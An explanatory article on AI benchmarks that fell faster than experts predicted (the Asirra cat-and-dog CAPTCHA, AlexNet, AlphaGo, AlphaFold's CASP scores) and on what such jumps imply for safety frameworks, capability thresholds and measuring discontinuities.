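# Benchmarks thought out of reach that fell suddenly, and what they mean for AI capability thresholds

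## Benchmarks, scaling trends and capability thresholds explained

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A simple one might have 400 exam questions, with the share of correct answers as the score. Since 2023, several companies that build the most advanced models have also tied safety decisions to test results. In published policies known as safety frameworks, they list dangerous abilities in advance, describe how they will test for them, and commit to extra safeguards or a halt once a model has one.

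A policy of this kind needs advance warning that a score is nearing the critical level, because strong safeguards take a long time to prepare. Many benchmark scores rise steadily enough to give that warning, but others have stayed near the bottom of the scale while experts called the task out of reach, then jumped past the predictions within months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts this unpredictability among the factors that make every other AI risk worse, because safety measures fall behind the abilities they are meant to contain.

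### What a score measures

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index between 0 and 1. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical noise in that gap, so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. Suppose the best model gets 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best gets 90%. The formula deliberately discounts large tests, treating 400 questions as if they were 20, so the noise is about 9 points. R is then 0.22 and the index is 0.95, which means the scores are too close to rank the five models.

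Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks in the study had saturated, and older ones were more likely to have saturated. Keeping the test questions private seemed to make little difference, but only four benchmarks had private questions, too few to be sure.

The same formula gives 0.87 for a test on which the top five models score between 2% and 4%. Akhtar and colleagues call this clustering near the floor stagnation, to distinguish it from saturation. A stagnant benchmark may only mark the limit of one method, though on a chart it looks like a hard limit. It can start to separate models again when the method changes. One such change was the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to work through a problem at length before answering.

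A scaling trend is a fitted relation between a model's score and its size, data or computation, which forecasters extend to predict the scores of larger models. If each tenfold increase in training computation has added 8 points so far, the trend predicts another 8 points for the next tenfold increase. Forecasters also fit trends over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length rose from a few seconds in 2019 to half an hour, doubling about every seven months.

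A smooth trend in overall performance can hide a jump in a single skill. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Language models improved at this sharply when researchers prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. This is a case of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. The models already had the ability, but a test without the right prompt would have missed it.

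Modern benchmark scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent, an AI system that acts in several steps towards a goal, as one model paired with one harness. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) likewise counts nine models run in five harnesses as 45 systems. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of repairs to real software, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one, without any retraining, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). A tester with only the early harness would have underestimated the model's score about tenfold.

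Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the old performance with a tenth of the computation, a model trained that way counts as having used ten times its actual computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes this multiplier as f(C), where the new method with computation C/f(C) matches the old method with computation C. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts GPT-4 at 100,000 to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, a model from about four years earlier, with better algorithms contributing a factor of perhaps 5 to 50.

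The adjustment matters for forecasting because it puts some apparent jumps back on the trend line. But the multiplier can depend on scale, so a gain measured on small models may not hold for large ones. The total also depends on which improvements are counted. If it includes those made after the main training run, the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is closer to ten million-fold.

### Thresholds and red lines

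A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised in advance to add safeguards or stop. If a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example in detail. X is the ability to coach a malicious actor to the point of having a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that even a determined user reliably fail to get that advice from the model, and that the developer store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

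Part of the attraction is that people can sign the same promise even if they disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than the tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests as "tripwires rather than forecasts", since the promise fixes who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. Keeping the promise still takes some sort of forecast, because a safeguard that takes a year to build requires a year's notice. The paper makes a similar point about governments, which have to settle far in advance who will respond to a crossed threshold and what powers the responders will have.

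Developers usually cannot test directly whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, since that would mean letting people try to build one. They mostly rely on rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it fails tasks the ability requires. For example, a model that cannot answer basic biology questions will not replace an expert adviser on biological weapons. But a model that answers them well may still be a poor adviser, so passing does not show that it has the dangerous ability. Failure is also weak evidence unless skilled testers have tried hard to get the model to succeed, a process called elicitation.

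Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them. He proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", roughly the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For a threshold about weapons, for example, the model might guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes, no practical test could show that it lacks the dangerous capability, and the developer should arguably act as though it has it. Limit evals are slow and expensive, which is a reason to prepare them before a sudden advance makes the easy tests useless.

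Developers can also act early by leaving a safety margin between the score that triggers action and the score thought to be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment calls this margin a buffer, which brings safeguards into force when the ability seems near, before it is clearly present.

A red line is the strictest kind of threshold, a capability or use that nobody is to reach or allow. Work can continue past an ordinary threshold once safeguards are in place, but not past a red line. The campaign *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples cover both uses and capabilities. Handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system is a decision that people make, so a sudden leap in a test score cannot bring it about. A ban on systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation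 concerns what a model is able to do, so somebody has to measure that ability, and the same problems with tests and warning apply.

### Three grounds for "out of reach"

When people call a task out of reach for AI, they may be extending a trend, reporting what experts think, or arguing that the current method cannot do it in principle. These claims can be wrong for different reasons.

The trend is the easiest to check. If a score has risen two points with each doubling of computation and has sixty points to go, it needs thirty more doublings, or about a billion times the computation, which no one is about to buy. This estimate is sound as long as the slope holds, but the slope reflects the methods that produced the earlier scores, and new methods could change it. Forecasts based on the same trends can also be wrong together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*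 (2026) describes checking them against base rates for technological development in general. Estimates from base rates are usually later than trend-based ones, so they do little to guard against progress that comes sooner than expected.

Surveys collect judgement where there is no good trend to extrapolate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that its respondents may be unreliable, since a long-running study of political forecasting had found experts less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. It counters that progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods even though single breakthroughs were not predictable, and that averaging many forecasts beats picking one forecaster at random. If that is right, surveys should be at their best when predicting broad progress over a decade, and near their worst when predicting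 whether a particular benchmark will fall next year.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematics and science problems that need novel insight. They also wrote that researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular ability will appear, so the list does not show how soon AI will be able to do anything on it.

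An argument that a task is impossible in principle can be correct and still apply to only one kind of program, even though such arguments sound the most final. For example, a program that only looks up stored answers cannot answer a question that nobody has asked before, however many answers it stores. A program of another kind may still do the task the following year. It therefore matters whether the argument covers every possible machine, every neural network, or only the systems people are building that year.

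In practice the grounds overlap. An expert answering a survey may be extending a trend by eye or relying on an argument in principle, so agreement between a survey and a trend line can be weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The measure used here comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the guide that this research group followed in its survey of abrupt advances in the history of technology. Divide the new progress by the earlier yearly rate, then subtract the years that actually passed:

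discontinuity = (new score − last score) / earlier gain per year − years elapsed

On a hypothetical benchmark, the best score rises from 10 to 20 over five years, or 2 points a year. In the sixth year, a new system scores 40. That 20-point gain would have taken ten years at the old rate but took only one, so the score has jumped ahead by about nine years. This is just short of the ten years AI Impacts requires to report a jump. It calls jumps of a hundred years or more large.

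A sudden jump in a benchmark score would be enough to defeat a safety framework. Suppose a developer believes that danger begins at a score of 40 and sets its trigger at 30. On the old trend, the score would rise from 20 to 30 in five years and reach 40 five years later, so the trigger appears to give five years' notice. If the score instead jumps from 20 to 40 between one yearly test and the next, no model sets off the trigger before the dangerous level is reached.

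The size of a discontinuity in years depends on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. A rise from 10 to 20 in five years could be linear growth of 2 points a year or a doubling every five years. If the score then jumps from 20 to 40 in one year, that is ten years of progress on the linear trend and five on the exponential one, so the discontinuity is either nine years or four. AI Impacts' researchers choose the curve by judgement and lean towards the exponential one when in doubt.

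The size of a discontinuity also depends on how fast results were already improving. If task lengths double every seven months, a jump from half an hour to four hours is three doublings, or 21 months of progress. If that eightfold gain happens in seven months, the discontinuity is only 14 months. On a benchmark that has risen by a tenth of a point a year, a ten-point gain in one year is a discontinuity of 99 years. The discontinuity measures how far a result departs from the past trend, not how capable or dangerous the new system is.

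AI Impacts marks a discontinuity as robust only if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks with an established trend, and it does not measure a discontinuity without at least two earlier data points. A year-old benchmark may have only a handful of scores, so a leap on it can be very large without breaking any trend that people had good reason to trust.

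## The cat-and-dog security test and the 2012 advance in image recognition

Websites relied on the limits of machine ability long before AI safety frameworks existed. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to check that a visitor is human, and it works only while programs are bad at the task. Early ones asked visitors to type distorted letters. As programs got better at reading them, site owners distorted the letters further, until people struggled too. In 2007 Microsoft Research introduced a replacement called Asirra, which showed 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked the visitor to pick out the cats.

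*Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) took its pictures of cats and dogs from Petfinder.com, a site that finds homes for pets. Animal shelters had already labelled about three million of them. People passed the test 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds. Elson told The Spokesman-Review (*Find the Felines*) that without such a test, robots would sign up for thousands of email accounts and send spam from them.

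### The 60% estimate

Elson and colleagues expected computers to have at most one chance in 54,000 of passing, "barring a major advance in machine vision". A program guessing at random would pass a single 12-photo test once in 4,096 tries, so their figure must also reflect extra safeguards against programs that keep trying.

A dataset page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, quotes a description of an informal poll of computer vision experts. They thought a program would struggle to get more than 60% of the photographs right without a major advance, because the pictures vary in background, angle, pose and lighting. A program that is right 60% of the time on each photograph would pass the full test about once in 459 tries.

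This was expert judgement, not a projection from a trend line. Vision researchers did have cause for pessimism. In January 2008 a team at MIT described a deliberately crude model that had matched the best systems on a popular image benchmark. The team concluded that the benchmark's pictures failed to capture the variability of the real world (*Computer vision may not be as good as thought*, 2008). That was a good reason to distrust high scores on tidy photographs, but the team's work did not measure how hard it was for a computer to tell cats from dogs.

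In March 2008, five months after the Asirra paper, Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* reported a program that labelled 82.7% of the photographs correctly. The program measured the colour and texture of each picture and used support vector machines, a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two groups. Microsoft kept its database secret, so Golle labelled 13,000 photographs by hand, as Yu and Yan recount in *Security Design in Human Computation Games*.

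The experts' estimate failed because someone made the effort to test it with existing tools, without any major advance in machine vision. Golle still thought that websites could use Asirra safely with the right precautions. Of the designers' proposed safeguards, penalising repeated failures helped against the attack, but giving partial credit for nearly correct answers weakened the test considerably.

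The task kept its reputation for being hard for computers even after Golle's attack. In 2009 Yu and Yan described the attack but still wrote that computer vision did not work well on cats and dogs, "otherwise the CAPTCHA would have no reason to exist at all". In April 2012, *finally a captcha that works for humans* (Bott, 2012) still recommended Asirra to readers tired of illegible letters.

### From one photograph to twelve

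A visitor passes Asirra only by getting all 12 photographs right. If a program labels each one correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of each other, it passes with probability p multiplied by itself 12 times:

chance of passing = p¹²

Golle's program classified 82.7% of photographs correctly, so its chance of getting all 12 right was 0.827¹², or about 10%. Another version of Golle's paper describes a classifier with 80.6% accuracy, which passed 7.5% of the time. An improvement of about two percentage points in accuracy per photograph thus raised the pass rate by more than a third.

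In 2012 Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, working outside Microsoft, reported in *Cats and Dogs* that their program had reached 92.9% accuracy on Asirra's pictures by looking for the shape of a cat's or dog's face. They had trained it only on their own collection of pet pictures, so keeping the Asirra database secret was no defence against it. Some websites still depended on the test at the time.

In September 2013, the competition site Kaggle opened a contest to tell cats from dogs (Lopez, 2013, *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs*), using photographs from Asirra. The winner, Pierre Sermanet, got 98.9% right, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). A program with that accuracy would pass Asirra's 12-photo test about 88% of the time.

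| Program | Correct per photograph | Chance of passing | Average tries per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 50% | 0.02% | 4,096 |
| Limit suggested by the expert poll | 60% | 0.2% | 459 |
| Golle, 2008 | 82.7% | 10% | 10 |
| Parkhi and colleagues, 2012 | 92.9% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Kaggle winner, 2014 | 98.9% | 88% | 1.1 |

Going from 50% to 60% per photograph adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of passing, while going from 85% to 95% adds 40. A site owner who counted only successful break-ins would have seen almost nothing during the early gains, then a collapse. (Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden jumps in AI come from all-or-nothing scoring like this.)

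For a spammer, though, the expected number of tries (last column) matters more than the pass rate, because a program that fails can try again. By this measure, most of the protection was gone by 2008, when Golle's result cut the expected number from 459 to 10, a factor of nearly fifty. Later results cut it by a further factor of nine.

The size of the final jump, in years of progress at the earlier rate, also depends on the measure used. Accuracy per photograph rose by 10.2 points between 2008 and 2012, or about 2.5 a year. The next six points took two years, which puts the Kaggle result only a few months ahead of the trend. The chance of passing the test had been rising by about 8 points a year and then rose by 46 in two years, which puts the result about four years ahead. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the earlier trend consists of two results from programs trained on different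 pictures.

### AlexNet

Sermanet's winning entry was a deep neural network, a program with many layers of simple units that learns the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, from examples. A deep network also learns what to measure. Golle and Parkhi's team had chosen by hand what their programs should measure, such as texture or the outline of a face, and left only the final decision to learning.

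This approach had broken through in 2012 at the ImageNet contest, an annual competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled pictures. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the judges counted an error if none was right. The network now known as AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, recall that most vision researchers had believed vision systems had to be carefully designed by hand. Those researchers had wrongly assumed, on theoretical grounds, that a network given only pictures and their labels would never learn the task.

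Four things made the network practical to train:

- **Convolution.** A small filter slides across the picture and applies the same weights at every position, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. AlexNet's first filters covered 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which takes 363 weights each. A unit connected to every pixel of the 224-by-224 picture would have needed about 150,000.
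- **Graphics processors.** These chips, built for video games, do thousands of simple calculations at once, and a neural network consists mostly of simple calculations. Training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards.
- **Rectified units.** A rectified unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Older units followed an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large inputs. Training relies on the slope of the curve to work out how to change the weights, so learning slows to a crawl on the flat parts. In a small trial, a network with rectified units learned about six times faster.
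- **Dropout.** AlexNet had 60 million weights, enough to memorise much of its training data instead of learning patterns that carry over to new pictures. In two of the layers, dropout switched off each unit with a probability of one half every time the network saw a training example. Since no unit could count on any other being present, each had to learn something useful by itself.

Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, and their main limitation had been scale. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that deep networks needed far more labelled data and computation before they could do well. In 1998 a top workstation took weeks to train a program to read handwritten digits, and LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition* notes that the results were substantially worse than a graphics processor could later achieve in under an hour. AlexNet's designers could not have trained it in a reasonable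 time on a 1998 workstation, and without ImageNet they would not have had enough labelled pictures.

On the 2010 version of the contest, the best error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.7% in about a year, and AlexNet cut it to 17.0% a year later. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken about three and a half years, so AlexNet was about two and a half years ahead of the trend. This discontinuity is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires, although the result changed the methods of the whole field. The trend again rests on only two earlier scores.

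The advance spread quickly to the cat-and-dog test because people could reuse networks that others had already trained. FastML's *yesterday a kaggler today a kaggle master* describes an entry that came eighth out of 215 in the Kaggle contest. The team ran the photographs through two ready-made networks and trained simple classifiers on the output. The runner-up seems to have done something similar, according to KDnuggets. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* reports that an enthusiast later matched the second-place score in 22 minutes.

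### What Asirra's designers could have watched

The obvious public indicator, a yearly image recognition contest called PASCAL VOC, would have misled them. *Classification, Detection and Segmentation of Deformable Animals in Images* (Parkhi, 2011) reports that the best systems in 2010 scored 47.7% on cats and 37.2% on dogs, against more than 55% on aeroplanes, buses and bicycles. Systems had to find the animal in a picture and draw a box around it, which is much harder than Asirra's task of telling a cat from a dog in a photograph known to show one or the other. Anyone who judged Asirra by these scores would have thought it secure two years after Golle had passed the test one time in ten.

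Accuracy on Asirra's own photographs was a far better guide, and Microsoft released 30,000 labelled ones for researchers trying to break the test. The designers could have set the highest pass rate they would tolerate from a program and calculated the accuracy per photograph needed to reach it. For example, a 1% pass rate on a test of 12 photographs corresponds to 68% accuracy on each, since 0.68¹² is about 0.01. Golle's first published accuracy was already well above 68%, so a useful warning would have required Microsoft to try to break the test before launch. Microsoft was better placed to do this than any outsider because it had access to three million labelled photographs, while Golle had 13,000.

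An early warning would also have given the designers time to fix the test. Using 33 photographs would have brought the chance of Golle's program passing back down to one in 459, while adding about a minute for each visitor. Achieving the same odds against the Kaggle winner's program would have taken about 555 photographs, or more than 20 minutes of sorting at the same pace. By then the designers needed a different kind of test. AlexNet's result had come more than a year before the Kaggle contest ended, but the designers would have noticed the danger only if they were following progress in image recognition generally as well as attacks on Asirra.

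Other picture tests replaced Asirra and also proved vulnerable to automated attack. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021) describes a program that solved about 96% of the challenges in hCaptcha, a widely used test. In 2026, general-purpose AI models routinely recognise everyday objects in photographs, so a picture puzzle by itself does little to separate people from programs. Websites that still use one usually combine it with other evidence, such as the visitor's browser and behaviour on the page. The puzzle mainly makes automated visits slower and more expensive.

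## Go and AlphaGo, 2014 to 2016

Neural networks like AlexNet also made computers strong at Go, a board game that programmers had worked on since the 1960s. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in 2014 the best Go programs still needed a head start of four stones to beat a top professional. Two years later AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played without a head start and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

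### Why chess methods failed at Go

A chess program lists the possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on as far as time allows. It then scores the resulting positions with a simple formula that largely adds up the value of the pieces. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain in *Go-bot, go* why this method did not transfer to Go. A chess player chooses among roughly 40 moves and a Go player among as many as 250, so looking four moves ahead means checking about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Scoring is the bigger problem. A queen is worth more than a pawn in nearly any position, but the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it and on which of them will survive.

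Go programs were no stronger than an average amateur until 2006, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method that changed this. Monte Carlo tree search avoids the scoring problem by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who wins. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those after move B only 54%, A looks better. In each round, the program follows a branch of the moves it has examined, plays one random game from the end of the branch, updates the win counts along that branch and adds a new position. It spends most rounds on moves that have done well and a few on moves it has barely tried.

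The new method, Monte Carlo search, also let Go programs benefit from extra processing power, because many processors can share the work of a search. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, recounts that extra power had done little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

Amateur Go players hold grades called dan, and each grade is worth a head start of about one stone. The program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on a popular Go server, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. Grace, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), found improvement of about one stone a year in several sets of results, but progress then slowed.

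### What the experts expected

In 1997 The New York Times suggested that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, according to *Notch one more for computers*. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, thought it would take about a decade, but doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part. In May 2014 Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who had written Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs, how long it would take. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. In a comment on *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that reprints much of the interview, a reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, then predicted that the combination would not match the best programs.

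Other forecasters expected a shorter wait. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, points out that nobody had polled experts systematically. About a year before AlphaGo's success became public, he asked Michael Bowling, who built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, about Go, and Bowling expected success within five years. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years.

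In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom used much the same trend, one dan a year from 6 dan in 2012, but estimated that programs would take about a decade to reach the top. The difference probably comes from how the professional grades are counted. These run from 1 to 9 dan above the amateur grades, so if each counts as a full step, a 6-dan amateur is about ten steps from the top. But computer-go.info counts a professional grade as only a third of a stone, which puts the best professionals at about 9 dan on the amateur scale. At one stone a year, a program at 6 dan in 2012 would have caught up with them in 2015.

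### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search but used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions. Its policy network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes how DeepMind trained the network on 28.4 million positions from an online Go server to predict the moves strong players had made.

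A copy of this network then improved by playing against versions of itself, as reinforcement learning made the moves that led to wins more likely. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a free tree-search program. A network trained only on human games had won 11%.

The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Successive positions in one game are nearly identical and share the same result, so a network trained on whole games could memorise results without learning to judge positions.

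During a search, AlphaGo favours moves with good average results so far, plus a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly. The bonus shrinks each time the program tries the move. When the search reaches a new position, the value network estimates the chance of winning, v. A smaller, faster network also plays the game out to the end, giving a result z of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. AlphaGo combines them:

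score of the position = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

With λ at one half, a position that the value network rates at 0.6 scores 0.8 if the quick game ends in a win. The program uses this score to update the average for every move that led to that position. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The policy network trained only to imitate people guided the search better than the stronger self-play copy. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) suggests that this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The self-play copy was still useful because its games produced a better value network.

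### Results and ratings

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against other leading programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. Fan Hui won two of five informal games with less time per move. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016 and beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

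The Elo scale rates players by their results against each other, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. In DeepMind's tests, the full single-machine program, which scored positions using both quick games and the value network, rated about 2,900. It rated about 2,400 with quick games alone and about 2,200 with the value network alone. Both of these reduced versions still rated above Crazy Stone, at about 1,900. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, attributes AlphaGo's strength to existing methods that DeepMind had refined and made to work together, rather than to any single new invention.

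| Program | Processors used while playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly under 48 ordinary, no graphics | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo, smallest test version | 48 ordinary, 1 graphics | about 2,200 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 ordinary, 8 graphics | about 2,900 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, 2015 | 1,202 ordinary, 176 graphics | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 48 of Google's neural-network chips | 3,739 |
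| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 of Google's neural-network chips | 5,185 |

### The hardware objection

Just before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage argued that AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs was weaker evidence of better methods than people assumed. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, while individuals, pairs or university groups had written most earlier programs. He could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, so he thought it unclear how much better than its predecessors it would have been on equal hardware.

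The ratings partly support this. AlphaGo rose from amateur to professional strength when it went from one graphics processor to eight, although the smallest version also had less time, only two seconds a move. The cluster added much less, winning 77% of its games against the single machine, a lead of about 200 rating points. The single machine was already about 1,000 points ahead of Crazy Stone.

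The older programs could not have gained that lead just by using more hardware. Grace's figures suggest that doubling the computation gave a Monte Carlo program about 100 points, and less as it got stronger. A gain of 1,000 points would then have taken at least ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computation. Crazy Stone did not use graphics processors, but AlphaGo's networks could. Much of the hardware's benefit therefore depended on the new method, just as an earlier change of method had let faster processors help again after 2006.

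Results from smaller teams help test the staffing argument. Brundage reports that one or two researchers at Facebook added neural networks to a Go program and improved it by two or three dan in a few months. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly also with neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. So adding neural networks could produce a couple of years' worth of progress quickly without DeepMind's staff, though neither program came close to Lee Sedol's level.

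### How far ahead of the trend

If each professional grade counts as a third of a stone, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol roughly when the old trend of one dan a year predicted. The best programs were at 6 dan in 2012, three stones below the top professionals, and the match came four years later. By this measure there was no discontinuity, but beating the best human sets only a lower limit on a program's strength, so AlphaGo may have been above the trend.

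Elo ratings give a larger jump. DeepMind equated one amateur dan with about 230 Elo points, so the version that beat Lee Sedol was about eight dan above Crazy Stone. If Crazy Stone was about as strong as the best programs of 2012, then at one dan a year AlphaGo made eight years of progress in four, a discontinuity of four years. That is close to Brundage's guess of "a few years ahead of schedule" and well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires.

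The jump looks bigger when compared with the slow years just before it. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, plotted the best ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. The ratings rose slowly up to 2012 and were much higher in 2016. But the server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph cannot show how much of the rise happened in those years.

There was also some public warning. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a network that beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without any search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. GNU Go was far from the best program, so a chart of record ratings would not have shown the result. But MIT Technology Review ran a headline that month predicting that neural networks would beat the best human players.

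Once the new method had produced a few results, a trend fitted to them predicted later performance quite well. Brundage took the relation between AlphaGo's hardware and its rating and extended it to the longer thinking time of the Lee Sedol match. He estimated that the program could reach a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level, even without better algorithms. The version that played Lee was rated 3,739.

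### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its tree search chose better moves than its network would have alone, and the network then learned to predict those moves and the winner of each game. Each improvement in the network made the next search stronger.

Plaat reports that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. He attributes the speed to the network learning from easy games first and harder ones later, because its opponent was always of equal strength and so started out weak. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 after 40 days. That was more than 1,400 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero played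 on 4 of Google's chips instead of 48.

This is strong evidence that better methods mattered, and it answers Brundage's question of whether AlphaGo's strength had depended on its large collection of human games. But AlphaGo Zero used the four chips only for playing. Its training was among the most computationally intensive of its time, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts it at the end of a 300,000-fold rise in training computation since AlexNet. Its results therefore cannot show what the new method would have achieved with an ordinary amount of training computation.

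### Beating superhuman programs

People later learned to beat superhuman Go programs consistently, although one would expect no human to have a realistic chance against a program rated 5,185. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attackers won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, though they did not play Go well in general. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could carry it out without a computer's help.

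Elo ratings come from games against opponents who are trying to play well. KataGo was superhuman against such opponents, but its rating did not predict how it would do against someone looking for its mistakes. Further training against the attack did not remove the underlying flaw.

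## Protein structure prediction and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA in bulk, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years for a single protein. In 2020 public databases held about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 shapes. Researchers had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for 50 years when, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 rivalled the accuracy of experiments on about two thirds of the proteins in a blind test. The program came from DeepMind, which also made AlphaGo.

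DeepMind's announcement of the result, *AlphaFold* (2020), cites an estimate of 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes for a typical protein, which is too many to check. Simulating the forces between atoms works only for small proteins of about 10 to 80 amino acids, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021). For decades the most accurate method was to adapt the known shape of a related protein, which fails when no related protein has a known shape.

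### CASP and its scores

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind contest that has run every two years since 1994. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found, or are about to find, but have not made public, so no program can have seen the answers in training. Entrants get the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results.

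The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains how assessors calculate it. They lay the predicted shape over the real one and measure how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its true position. They then average the percentages of atoms that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 angstroms wide):

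GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 40% of the atoms are within 1 angstrom, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70. Random predictions score about 20. At 50 the overall fold is usually right, and at about 90 a prediction is competitive with an experiment.

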